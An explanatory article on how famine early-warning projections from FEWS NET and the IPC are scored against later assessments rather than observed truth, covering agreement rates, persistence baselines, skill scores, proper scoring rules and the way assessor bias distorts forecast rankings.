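# Judging early-warning forecasts by later assessments when the truth cannot be observed

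## Forecasts that cannot be checked directly

An early warning is a forecast meant to let people act before a harm occurs. Evaluators usually judge a forecaster by comparing her forecasts with what happened. For some forecasts, nobody ever records what happened, so evaluators instead compare the forecast with what experts later judged the situation to be. They have done this most often with famine warnings. Forecasts about the abilities and dangers of AI systems raise the same difficulty.

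In February, analysts at the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US Agency for International Development set up in 1985, might project that a district in Somalia will be in food crisis in June. *How We Make Projections* says that FEWS NET issues an outlook every February, June and October, each looking eight months ahead. "Crisis" is one phase on a five-phase scale that FEWS NET adapted from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, charities and other bodies. *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) describes the phases roughly as follows:

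| Phase | Name | Condition of households |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | They meet their essential food and other needs |
| 2 | Stressed | They eat just enough but cannot afford some other needs |
| 3 | Crisis | They have gaps in food consumption, or high acute malnutrition |
| 4 | Emergency | They have large gaps, very high acute malnutrition and excess deaths |
| 5 | Famine | They face extreme gaps, starvation and very high mortality |

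No instrument can measure the district's phase in June, so analysts judge it from food prices, harvests, reports of fighting, and surveys asking households what they ate and whether they skipped meals. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025) describes the IPC's procedure in detail. A working group from UN agencies, charities and national institutions debates in private until it reaches consensus, and an area enters phase 3 when at least 20% of its people are in phase 3 or worse. FEWS NET leaves the decision to its analysts, without a formal consensus among partners. Either way, an evaluator compares the February projection with another judgment, and marks the projection correct if the June record shows phase 3 and wrong if it shows phase 2.

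A forecast is a claim made in advance about a state or an event. It may name a category ("phase 3") or a probability ("70%"). Ground truth is the actual state or event, here how badly off the people of the district are in June. A later assessment, such as the June classification, is a judgment made at or after the forecast date that stands in for ground truth. The assessor is the person, panel, or institution that makes the later assessment.

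Studies of famine forecasts blur the difference between a later assessment and the truth. In *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections*, Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues (2024) compare projections with "ground truth assessments", which are FEWS NET's own next round of classifications. Seyffer and colleagues more accurately call this kind of comparison a test of internal consistency, since the projection and the assessment may share data, assumptions and experts.

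### Why the truth may be missing

Food crisis is what statisticians call a latent variable, something real that researchers can only infer from signs. For hunger, the signs include scores for the quality of a household's diet, scales of reported hunger and indices of how people cope with shortage. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* notes that these indicators often correlate only weakly and can point to different phases for the same place at the same time. Even a single sign needs interpreting, because well-fed households commonly eat wild foods in some places, while people elsewhere turn to them only in acute distress. Better surveys would narrow the range of plausible answers, but researchers have not found any indicator, or mix of indicators, that reliably represents food crisis as a whole.

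A long wait for the outcome is a milder obstacle. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a question about whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030. Everyone will know the answer when that date arrives, but an agency that wants to hire good forecasters now, another of the paper's examples, cannot wait that long. If it relies on an interim assessment, that assessment can be corrected once the outcome is known.

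Forecasts are even harder to check when the warning changes the event. In September 2022 FEWS NET (2022) warned that famine would probably occur between October and December in three areas in and around the Baidoa and Burhakaba districts of Somalia. The warning was based on information that funding shortages would leave these areas with minimal food aid in November and December. Famine did not occur, or at least assessors did not find it. In December the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Somalia* (2022) endorsed a classification of phase 4 for the period.

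The committee's projection assumed too little aid, rainfall well below average, rising prices and a high risk of epidemics. Aid agencies had scaled up their response, but the rains, though poor, were also better than forecast in July, and most prices had stabilised at a high level. Epidemics did occur, with a measles outbreak that killed many people. The committee credits local communities and aid workers with keeping the situation below famine. They may well deserve that credit, but rainfall and prices also turned out better than assumed. A later survey cannot show what would have happened without the extra aid, so it cannot settle whether the forecast was wrong.

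Hope Michelson, an economist who has studied the IPC's accuracy, says of such assessments in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong." A correct forecast becomes wrong in this way only if someone acts on it. Before the Somali famine of 2011, FEWS NET gave timely and accurate warnings but decision-makers did not act on them, according to an evaluation by Hillbruner and Moloney cited by Seyffer and colleagues.

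A similar problem arises in neurological prognosis, the subject of *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026). Once doctors choose a treatment, they may never be able to observe how the patient would otherwise have fared.

Finally, people may disagree about what would count as the event. On 22 August 2025, the Famine Review Committee determined that Gaza Governorate was in famine. In *Rethinking current famine classification*, de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey take the case as a reason to re-examine how the IPC sets its thresholds. They object in particular to a single mortality threshold for all famines, which they think can mask a famine's effects. Suppose a forecaster had predicted "famine" in a region, and deaths there stayed just below the threshold while starvation spread. Even perfect data on deaths and diets would not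 settle whether she was right unless the parties first agreed on what "famine" meant.

### Later assessments and other substitutes

A proxy is any quantity that an evaluator uses in place of ground truth to score forecasts. Later assessments are one kind of proxy, and results that hold only for other kinds are easy to misapply to them.

Economists often have only noisy estimates of the quantities they study, such as the true volatility of a share price over a day or the true growth of an economy over a quarter. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) mentions both examples in a mathematical treatment of when a proxy can replace the variable of interest. Such estimates can be badly wrong, but the procedures that produce them normally take no account of what anyone predicted, whereas a panel of analysts may have read the forecast before making its assessment.

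Forecasters can also be scored against the predictions of a group. To produce scores before a question resolves, Witkowski and colleagues compare each forecaster with the average of all the forecasts on the question, adjusted further towards 0 or 1. A later assessor, by contrast, can consider what has happened since the forecast, although she may do so poorly.

Some measurable outcomes stand for something broader or later. A college may count graduations to measure "academic success", and a hospital may count readmissions to measure quality of care. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses these examples and calls the possible gap between the outcome and what it stands for a proxy-construct mismatch. The count of graduations may be exact, but graduating may not be what the college wanted to know about. In the Somali district, by contrast, the assessors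 are judging the same thing the forecast was about, on the same scale, but they may have judged it incorrectly.

Because a later assessment is a judgment, assessors can disagree, and an evaluator has to decide what their disagreement means. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* argues that when an outcome can never be observed, disagreement should not be treated as error and settled by majority vote, since it may reflect real uncertainty about the patient. Its experiments therefore turn the experts' opinions into probabilities. For an early warning, if six of ten assessors judged that a crisis occurred, the evaluator would record 0.6 rather than 1.

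### Scoring the forecasts

The simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of forecasts that match the later assessment. For Somalia between 2017 and 2025, Seyffer and colleagues found agreement of 61.8% for FEWS NET and 64.5% for the IPC. Papers on the subject usually call this rate "accuracy", but it measures accuracy only if the later assessment is correct.

Agreement rates make forecasters look better than they are when crises are rare, as Bertetti and colleagues point out. Suppose assessors later place 10 of 100 districts in crisis. A forecaster who never warns of a crisis agrees with the assessors on 90% of districts. Another forecaster warns about 15 districts, including 8 of the assessors' 10. The assessors did not confirm 7 of her warnings, and she missed 2 of the districts they placed in crisis, so her agreement rate is 91%, only one percentage point higher than that of the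 forecaster who never warns.

Precision and recall show the difference. Precision is the share of warnings that the assessment confirms, here 8 out of 15, or 53%. Recall is the share of assessed crises that the forecaster had warned about, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The forecaster who never warns has a recall of zero. Evaluators often combine precision and recall in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.64 for the forecaster who warned. The F1 score weighs the two equally, so someone who thinks a missed famine is much worse than a false alarm should look at recall separately.

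For forecasts that come as probabilities, the standard tool is the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write it as

$$S = (p - y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and evaluators average it over many forecasts. (Some authors, Witkowski and colleagues among them, use $1 - (p-y)^2$, so that higher is better.)

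Squaring the difference looks arbitrary, but it has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of a crisis is $q$ and reports $p$. By her own lights she expects a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

She cannot affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only if she reports $p = q$, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The distance $|p-y|$ is not proper. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 if she reports 70% but only 0.30 if she reports 100%, so she can lower her expected penalty by exaggerating.

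The term $q(1-q)$ in the formula means that some questions are harder than others. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability expects a Brier score of 0.25 on an even chance and 0.09 on a 10% chance, so average scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier and logarithmic scores, all give the true probability the best expected score, but they can rank other forecasts differently. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, the true probability is 0.7, and a forecast of 0.79 has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.6 but a worse expected logarithmic score.

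Calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. She can be calibrated and still nearly useless if she gives every district the long-run average.

All of these tools require a known outcome $y$. Usually it is known, as in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment for testing AI systems as forecasters that scores their probabilities against realised outcomes with the Brier score and measures of accuracy and calibration. With a later assessment, the evaluator uses the assessor's verdict in place of $y$, and an error in that verdict can reverse the ranking of forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of crisis, another gives 30%, and the crisis occurs. Against the truth, their Brier scores are $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ and $(0.3-1)^2 = 0.49$, where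 lower is better. If the assessors mistakenly record "no crisis", the scores become $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ and $(0.3-0)^2 = 0.09$.

### What to ask of any such check

One mistaken assessment can distort a single comparison. Over hundreds of forecasts, the result depends on the size and kind of the assessor's errors, which are noise if they average to zero and bias otherwise. The IPC's record may contain both. *Inside the black box* reports signs that its working groups treat the same indicators inconsistently from one assessment to the next, whereas *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* finds a consistent tendency to count too few people as hungry. The choice of assessor also matters. Tulane University (2025) compared IPC classifications with those from another method, CARI, across 1,044 areas in 11 countries and found only moderate alignment, so the same forecasts could score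 well against one and poorly against the other.

A forecast can also influence the event it predicts or the analysts who later assess that event. Changing the event, as the Somali warning of 2022 may have done, makes a good forecast look bad. Influence on the analysts can have the opposite effect. FEWS NET's analysts write both the February projection and the June classification, and if they are reluctant to depart from their projection, the agreement rate will rise even though their forecasts are no better.

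Finally, a forecaster's record depends on which cases anyone assessed. Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* describes a report on food crises that selected 65 countries and territories for analysis. For 18 of them, the report had no data on acute food insecurity, or none that met its technical requirements, partly because of restrictions on collecting or sharing data. Forecasters have no record in places where a government keeps surveyors out, though hunger may well be worse there than in the places surveyors can reach.

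## Agreement with later assessments, and what to compare it with

Every FEWS NET outlook contains an assessment of the current situation, a near-term projection and a medium-term projection. FEWS NET's *Ethiopia Acute Food Insecurity Classification* (2019), for example, maps the phase of each area in October 2019, the most likely phase from October to January, and the most likely phase from February to May 2020. The next outlook, in February, includes a new map of the current situation, and an evaluator can check the projections made in October against it.

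FEWS NET's analysts make projections by setting out assumptions about rainfall, prices, conflict and harvests, and working out what these would mean for households. They assign each area a single phase, without a probability, so the map does not show a famine that is possible but unlikely. FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2025) explains that analysts instead declare a "risk of Famine" for a country when famine is not the most likely outcome but would be likely under a credible alternative scenario. If the famine then happens, an evaluator who scores only the maps records a miss, even though FEWS NET had warned of it.

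In Somalia, IPC working groups usually publish two analyses a year, each after a rainy season, according to Seyffer and colleagues. An analysis gives current phases, which hold for one to three months, and a projection, which typically covers three to five months.

### Matching projections to assessments

Bertetti and colleagues compare each near-term projection with the current situation in the next outlook. On the Ethiopian dates above, the near-term projection made in October runs to January, while the next assessment describes February, so the two never cover the same month. If a district enters crisis in February, they count an error against a forecast for October to January. Seyffer and colleagues avoid this by using FEWS NET's medium-term projection, whose first month is the month of the next assessment. Both papers check an October outlook about four months later, in February, even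 though one tests "near-term" projections and the other "medium-term" ones. Neither tests what FEWS NET projected for March, April or May.

Seyffer and colleagues use a different rule for IPC projections because these rarely overlap with later assessments. They match a projection with an assessment that begins just after the projection ends, so a projection for February to May goes with an assessment for June. The IPC's lead times also vary more, from about one month to six.

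Evaluators must also decide what counts as one forecast. FEWS NET assigns phases to livelihood zones, areas whose people obtain food and income in similar ways. These zones differ greatly in size, and their borders change over time. Backer and Billing (2021) therefore used a fixed grid in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*. A companion paper, *Visualizing trends in food security across Africa, 2009–2020* (2021), describes the grid. Each cell spans half a degree of latitude and longitude, or roughly 55 km a side near the equator.

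Bertetti and colleagues object that counting by grid cell includes a large zone many times. They lay livelihood zones over administrative boundaries and count each area of overlap once. If a FEWS NET projection is right about a zone that fills 20 grid cells and wrong about a zone that fills one, agreement is 95% by grid cell but 50% by zone. Neither method accounts for population, and a wrong forecast for a crowded district may matter more than a right one for a large, nearly empty rangeland. Bertetti and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work could count households instead.

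The evaluators also differ in how they classify areas that contain more than one phase. Bertetti and colleagues use the worst phase present, which affects 3 to 5% of their data, while Seyffer and colleagues use the phase that covers most of the district. A district mostly in phase 2 with a pocket of phase 4 would count as phase 4 under the first rule and phase 2 under the second.

### What the evaluations found

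Choularton and Krishnamurthy (2019), in *How accurate is food security early warning?*, compared projections for Ethiopia with later assessments from January 2011 to June 2017. They found that agreement was high overall, but lower in the north-east, which is generally short of food, and that it dropped significantly during the El Niño of 2015 and 2016. Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva (2020), in *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions*, extended the work to the Greater Horn of Africa. They traced the errors mainly to complex weather and conflict, and judged uncertainty about the weather to be twice as important as conflict.

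The later evaluations give overall percentages:

| Evaluation | Coverage | Unit | Projection tested | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backer and Billing | 25 countries, 2009–2020 | Grid cell | FEWS NET, medium term | 84% |
| Bertetti and colleagues | 24 African countries and Yemen, from 2016 | Overlap of administrative area and livelihood zone | FEWS NET, near term | 78% |
| Seyffer and colleagues | Somalia, 2017–2025 | District | FEWS NET, medium term | 61.8% |
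| Seyffer and colleagues | Somalia, 2017–2025 | District | IPC, first projection | 64.5% |

Most of the drop in the table's last column comes from the choice of country rather than from FEWS NET's forecasts getting worse. Bertetti and colleagues did find a slight decline, averaging 3%, between 2017–2019 and the years from 2020 on. But their figures vary much more by country, from 57% for Somalia (lower than the figure Seyffer and colleagues report) and 60% for South Sudan to about 92% for Uganda and Cameroon.

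These differences reflect conditions in the countries as much as the forecasters' skill. Uganda is in phase 1 most of the time, so a forecast of phase 1 is usually right. The causes of hunger are steadier and better understood in Cameroon than in South Sudan, where fighting breaks out with little notice. In Somalia, agreement was especially low in the second half of 2019, when very heavy rain after a long drought caused floods that drove people from their homes. Adding more countries like Uganda to the sample would raise the overall rate of agreement even if no forecast improved.

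The table's two figures for Somalia are not a fair comparison of FEWS NET and the IPC either. The matching rules differ, and Seyffer and colleagues had 24 pairs of periods for FEWS NET but only 12 for the IPC. Each pair covers many districts, but the districts share the same rains and wars, so there are far fewer independent tests than districts. The IPC series also lacks June 2021 to July 2022, part of a long drought, because district-level data were not available for those months. A lead of 2.7 percentage points means little under these conditions.

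All the evaluations that break down results by severity find that agreement is lowest where hunger is most severe. Backer and Billing report that agreement "drops sharply with ascending food insecurity" and that errors were more often over-projections, in which the projected phase was higher than the one later assessed. According to *Five levels of famine prevention*, the agreement rate they found for phase 5 was only 29%. In Somalia, Seyffer and colleagues found agreement below 50% for phases 3 and 4 under both systems. When either system projected phase 4, the later assessment was lower more often than it was the same.

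Over-projection was also the commoner error in Somalia as a whole:

| | Agreed | Projected too high | Projected too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET | 61.8% | 26.6% | 11.6% |
| IPC | 64.5% | 22.0% | 13.6% |

Evaluators often add that the errors were small. Bertetti and colleagues report that 98.7% were within one phase, but it is unclear whether this is a share of all projections or only of the wrong ones. In Somalia, 93.3% of FEWS NET's mismatches and 96.9% of the IPC's were off by no more than one phase. These figures are less reassuring than they seem. A forecaster who wrote "phase 2" for every district in Africa would be within one phase of every assessment of 1, 2 or 3, and would be further off only for emergencies and famines. An error of one phase can also be the difference between phase 2 and phase 3, where crisis begins.

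### The forecast that nothing will change

Whether 78% is a good agreement rate depends on the rate that forecasts made without any skill would reach. The usual comparison is the persistence baseline, the forecast that every area will stay in the phase of its last assessment. It can be made without predicting rain, prices or war.

Bertetti and colleagues tested this rule and two others. Their paper gives the average for persistence as "0.76%", which must be a slip for 76%, since 0.76% would mean that nearly every area changed phase between nearly every pair of outlooks. A rule that repeats the worse of the last two assessments scored 74%, and one that repeats the assessment from the same season a year earlier scored 67%. The paper reports that FEWS NET's projections beat all three rules, but they beat persistence by only about two percentage points.

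A skill score expresses the gain over a baseline as a share of the gain that was possible. If the projections agree with the later assessment in $A$ per cent of cases and the baseline in $B$ per cent, then

$$\text{skill} = \frac{A - B}{100 - B} = \frac{78 - 76}{100 - 76} = \frac{2}{24} \approx 8\%.$$

A perfect record would score 100%, a record no better than the baseline would score zero, and a worse one would score below zero. FEWS NET's projections thus captured about 8% of the possible improvement over assuming no change. Rounding may have shifted each of the percentages behind this figure by up to half a point, so the skill could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%. Changing the baseline makes a bigger difference. The same projections have a skill of 15% against the worse of the last two assessments and 33% against the same season last year, so an evaluator can make a forecaster look better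 by choosing a weak baseline.

Persistence is the strongest of the three here, and it should be the default for forecasts of anything that changes slowly. Comparing forecasts with it can also change which ones look good. Suppose, for illustration, that persistence would score 92% in Uganda and 45% in Somalia. FEWS NET's 92% in Uganda would then show no skill, while its 57% in Somalia would show a skill of 12/55, or 22%. The analysts would have added the most in Somalia, even though it had the worst agreement rate.

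In *Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning*, Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues (2024) built a forecasting model for Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia. Their persistence baseline did much better in crop-farming areas than in areas where people live mainly from livestock. They suggest this is because phases varied less in the crop-farming areas.

FEWS NET's analysts are still needed, because the persistence baseline copies their last assessment and nobody could use it if they stopped assessing. A small average skill may also reflect considerable skill at foreseeing change, offset by many false alarms.

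### Counting the changes separately

An invented example shows how that can happen. Take 100 districts assessed in February and again in June, and a forecaster whose agreement rate is the same 78%:

| What the assessments show | Districts | Persistence agrees | Forecaster agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase did not change | 76 | 76 | 68 |
| District entered crisis (from below phase 3 to phase 3 or above) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
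| Phase changed in some other way | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| All districts | 100 | 76 | 78 |

The forecaster predicted 10 of the 24 changes, including half of the new crises. She also predicted changes in 8 districts that stayed the same. Subtracting these 8 errors from the 10 successes gives her lead of two points.

Persistence cannot predict a new crisis, because it projects crisis only in districts that are already in crisis. Its 76% agreement comes entirely from districts where conditions did not change, and where an aid agency would have learned nothing new from an early warning.

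Recall does not show this weakness unless the evaluator calculates it only for new crises. Suppose that 20 of the 76 unchanged districts were in crisis in both months. With the 10 new ones, 30 districts are in crisis in June. Persistence correctly projected 20 of them, so its recall is a respectable 67% even though it missed all 10 new crises.

Busker and colleagues scored forecasts on crisis onsets, using FEWS NET's assessments from 2019 to 2022. They counted an onset only when an area moved from below phase 3 to phase 3 or above, which gave them 153 onsets. In crop-farming areas, FEWS NET's outlooks had a hit rate (the share of onsets predicted) of roughly 25 to 65% up to three months ahead, while the authors' model predicted none. The two performed about equally well in areas that depend on livestock. The model's hit rate was about 20% in purely pastoral areas and 20 to 50% in areas that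 combine livestock with crops.

FEWS NET raised more false alarms than the model at every lead time. Busker and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as the share of cases without an onset in which a forecast wrongly predicted one, and for their model it was generally under 10%. Because onsets are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most warnings are wrong. If 10 districts in 100 enter crisis, for example, a forecaster with a hit rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5% gives two correct warnings and four or five false ones.

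FEWS NET's hit rates are well below the 78% and 84% in the broader evaluations, and they are closer to what an aid agency needs to know. Choularton and Krishnamurthy had already found mixed results for transitions into crisis in Ethiopia. Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva found that projections tended to be more accurate where such transitions are frequent, possibly because analysts there understand the causes better. The World Bank's *Predicting Food Crises* also tried to forecast outbreaks, and found that statistical predictions compared favourably with expert outlooks, particularly at longer horizons.

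There is a similar case for scoring the severe phases separately, because organisations use them to decide when to release money. Seyffer and colleagues describe the Red Cross's drought plan for Zimbabwe, which uses a FEWS NET projection of phase 4 as one of its two triggers. That plan doesn't depend on how well FEWS NET distinguishes phase 1 from phase 2, but areas in those phases can account for much of an agreement rate. A severe phase that persists also matters to relief planners, even though it is not an onset. An evaluator should therefore report separate scores for severe phases and onsets.

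These narrower scores also have drawbacks. Only 22 of the 153 onsets were in the mixed farming and herding areas, so four more hits would raise the hit rate there by 18 percentage points. Busker and colleagues also marked a forecast wrong if it put the start of a crisis one assessment too early, though an aid agency might have welcomed the extra months. And a change of phase depends on two assessments, so a mistake in either can create a false onset or hide a real one.

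### When over-warning makes sense

An agreement rate counts a false alarm and a missed crisis equally, but hardly anyone who works on famine would consider them equally bad. Seyffer and colleagues see the excess of high projections in Somalia as precautionary, and appropriate where underestimating a crisis could lead to deaths.

Suppose a needless response costs $c$ and a missed crisis costs $m$. If the probability of crisis in a district is $p$, warning costs $(1-p)c$ on average and staying silent costs $pm$. Warning is the cheaper choice when

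$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}.$$

If a missed crisis does four times as much harm as a needless response, the threshold for warning is a one in five chance of crisis. If 20 districts each have a 30% chance, on average 6 of them will enter crisis. A forecaster who warns about all 20 will then be right about 6 and raise 14 false alarms, which gives her an agreement rate of 30% and causes 14 units of harm. A forecaster who warns about none will have a higher agreement rate, 70%, but the 6 missed crises will cause more harm, 24 units.

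A post on the World Bank's development blog describes a forecasting model built on this reasoning. Because crises are rare and expensive, a model tuned to be right on average tends to predict that nothing will happen, and the post calls such models "not useful" for prediction. The researchers instead had the user state how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed outbreak, and calibrated the predictions accordingly.

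This defence works less well for FEWS NET, which defines its projections as the most likely outcome and has a separate "risk of Famine" label for a less likely disaster. Under that definition, an analyst who thinks phase 3 is most likely should write phase 3, and caution belongs in the decision about when to act. If she writes phase 4 to be safe, an aid agency that has already set a low threshold for action will be more cautious than it intended, and may spend money on a crisis that does not come and have less for the next one.

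An excess of high projections also does not prove that anyone meant to be cautious. In Somalia, the largest errors came towards the end of droughts or after them, and Seyffer and colleagues suggest that analysts overestimated how long the droughts' effects would last. Relief prompted by the warnings, or a tendency of later assessments to count too few hungry people, could produce the same pattern.

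Forecasting systems with similar agreement rates can differ greatly in how often they forecast severe hunger. Over the whole period, FEWS NET's projections for Somalia averaged phase 2.43 against 2.26 for its assessments, while the IPC's averaged 2.30 against 2.28. In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET projected phase 4 or 5 in 20 to 30% of months and the IPC in no more than 10%. When FEWS NET shut down temporarily after cuts to US aid, some agencies had to rely on IPC data instead. An agency that switched while keeping the same trigger would have acted far less often, even though the two systems' agreement rates differ by less than three percentage points. Seyffer and colleagues conclude that agencies need to recalibrate their triggers for each source.

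### Calling the assessment "ground truth"

*A slow rainy season onset is a reliable harbinger of drought*, a study of sub-Saharan Africa, describes FEWS NET's current assessments as "the best surrogate available" to observations. That is more accurate than "ground truth", which is what Busker and colleagues and Bertetti and colleagues call these later classifications. Bertetti and colleagues also suggest field studies that would compare FEWS NET's projections with ground-truth data, though they note that these would be slow and expensive. The field studies would be unnecessary if the classifications were already the truth.

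There are decent reasons to score the projections against later assessments. Bertetti and colleagues considered using the World Food Programme's measures of household diets and coping, or prices and incomes, but concluded that each would capture only one side of food security. Later assessments are the best available standard, but they can still be wrong. FEWS NET draws both maps, so the 78% is the rate at which its projection in one outlook matched its own assessment in the next. If analysts cannot get into a district and, for want of better information, put it in phase 2 in October and again in February, it counts as agreement even if both classifications are wrong.

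The wording also presumes which was wrong when a projection and the later assessment disagree. Bertetti and colleagues found the worst drop in agreement for projections made in the summer of 2020. They attribute most of it to FEWS NET overestimating the short-term effects of the COVID-19 pandemic, especially in Yemen and Sudan, where it projected emergencies that "thankfully, did not occur". They may well be right, but comparing the two maps cannot show whether the projection was too high or the later assessment too low.

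Forecasting models trained on assessments have the same problem. Busker and colleagues trained theirs to predict FEWS NET's assessments, and at short lead times the previous assessment was one of its most important inputs. If FEWS NET's analysts are slow to recognise a deterioration in some region, a model that reproduces the delay will score better against their assessments than one that detects the deterioration when it begins.

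## When errors in the assessment cancel out and when they mislead

Assessment errors can mislead a comparison of two forecasters when they are related to the gap between the two forecasts. Errors of only a few percentage points can then put the worse forecaster first, whereas an assessor whose errors are unrelated to the gap can be wrong about most districts and still rank the forecasters correctly. For squared error, this follows from a few lines of algebra.

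### Squared error

Let $Y$ be the true share of a district's people who are in phase 3 or worse, and let $A$ be the share that the assessor records. The assessor's error is $e = A - Y$. Two forecasters predicted shares of $f$ and $g$. Against the assessment, the first forecaster's squared error is

$$(f-A)^2 = (f-Y-e)^2 = (f-Y)^2 - 2e(f-Y) + e^2.$$

The second forecaster's is the same with $g$ in place of $f$. When the evaluator subtracts one from the other, $e^2$ drops out because it appears in both, and so does the term $2eY$. This leaves

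$$(f-A)^2 - (g-A)^2 = \left[(f-Y)^2 - (g-Y)^2\right] - 2e(f-g).$$

The evaluator can compute the left-hand side, but she wants the part in square brackets, which is negative if the first forecaster was closer to the truth. The last term is the distortion. If $e(f-g)$ averages zero over many districts, the distortion disappears and she gets the same ranking she would have gotten if she knew the truth.

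Suppose the true share is 30%, the first forecaster said 32% and the second said 25%:

| Share the assessor records | First forecaster's squared error | Second forecaster's squared error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (the truth) | 4 | 25 | −21 |
| 36% | 16 | 121 | −105 |
| 24% | 64 | 1 | +63 |
| 36% and 24% equally often | 40 | 61 | −21 |

The last row is pure noise. Both scores rise by 36, the square of the assessor's error, and the difference stays at −21.

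Noisy assessments still make a good forecaster look less skilful than she is when they are used in a skill score. Against the truth, the first forecaster's error is 84% smaller than the second's (21 out of 25), but against the noisy assessments it is only 34% smaller (21 out of 61). Noise also means that the evaluator needs more cases. Each comparison in the example comes out 84 points above or below the true difference of 21, so the evaluator would need about 64 independent districts like this one before that difference was twice its standard error.

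Suppose the assessor always records 6 points too few. Every district then looks like the third row, and the second forecaster wins with a squared error of 1 against 64, despite being further from the truth. Adding more districts does not correct this. An assessor who always recorded 6 points too many would exaggerate the first forecaster's lead. A constant bias favours the forecast that errs in the same direction, and even a small bias can change the ranking. Here the ranking flips once the recorded share falls below 28.5%, halfway between the two forecasts, so an undercount of two points is enough.

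Over many districts, a constant bias $c$ in the assessments changes the average difference between the two forecasters' scores by $-2c$ times the average gap between their forecasts. If the forecasters predict the same share on average, the bias doesn't change the average score difference, even if they disagree about every district.

Errors that average to zero can also mislead. An assessor who hedges might record 20% for a district where the truth is 10%, and 40% for one where it is 50%, giving errors of +10 and −10 percentage points. Judged against these assessments, a forecaster who predicted both districts exactly has a squared error of 100 on each, while one who hedged with 20% and 40% has a perfect score. The assessor erred in the same direction as the hedging forecaster in both districts, so $e(f-g)$ was negative both times, where $e$ is the assessor's error, $f$ the exact forecast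 and $g$ the hedged one. Assessors who choose a middle phase when they have little data would reward hedged forecasts in this way.

### Scores that noise distorts

Financial economists worked out much of this because they never see the volatility they forecast, which is the variance of a share's return on a given day, conditional on what was known the day before. Afterwards they have only the return itself. If returns average zero, the squared return equals the true variance on average, but it may be far off on any one day.

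In *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (2004 working paper, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2011), Patton calls a score "robust" if, on average, it ranks any two forecasts the same way against any unbiased proxy as it does against the true variance. A proxy is unbiased in this sense if its error averages zero given everything the forecasters could have known when they made their forecasts. That includes the gap between the forecasts, so the error cannot be correlated with it. The hedging assessor's errors don't meet this condition, because anyone who knew which district was worse off could have predicted their direction.

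Hansen and Lunde showed in 2006 that a score is robust if its second derivative with respect to the proxy does not depend on the forecast. For squared error, $(A-f)^2$, that derivative is 2 for every forecast. The second derivative measures how sharply the score curves, and noise in the proxy adds an average penalty that depends on this curvature. If the curvature is the same for every forecast, the penalty is too.

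Patton then found the full set of robust scores, under some technical conditions. They all have the form

$$L(A,f) = B(A) + \tilde{C}(f) + C(f)(A-f),$$

where $C$ is a decreasing function and $\tilde{C}$ is its antiderivative. Squared error is the case $B(A)=A^2$, $C(f)=-2f$ and $\tilde{C}(f)=-f^2$. The formula looks forbidding, but the reason it works is simple. $B(A)$ is the same for every forecaster, and the only other place where the assessment appears is $C(f)A$, which is linear in $A$. An unbiased error therefore adds $C(f)e$, which averages to zero.

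Absolute error, $|A-f|$, where $A$ is the assessment and $f$ the forecast, can favor the wrong forecast even when the assessments are unbiased. Suppose the true share in crisis is 20%, and an assessor overlooks some of the hunger and records 10% four times out of five, but records 60% the fifth time. His assessments are unbiased because they average $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 60 = 20$. A forecast of 20% has an average absolute error of $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 40 = 16$, while a forecast of 10% scores better, with an average of $0.2 \times 50 = 10$. Under squared error the averages are 400 and 500, so the correct forecast scores better. Absolute error rewards forecasts of the median assessment, which can differ from the truth when the assessor's errors are lopsided.

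Squared returns are lopsided, with many small values and a few very large ones. Patton examined nine commonly used scores and found that only two were robust. With normally distributed returns, the forecasts that did best under the other seven ranged from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it. Researchers had adopted several of these scores to keep a few extreme days from dominating the results, and so had sometimes preferred a worse forecast to a better one.

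More accurate proxies reduce the distortion. One of the non-robust scores compares the square roots of the proxy and the forecast. With a single daily return as the proxy, the best-scoring forecast is about 64% of the true variance. In a simple model where volatility is constant within the day, the figure is 96% with the sum of squared half-hourly returns and 99% with five-minute returns.

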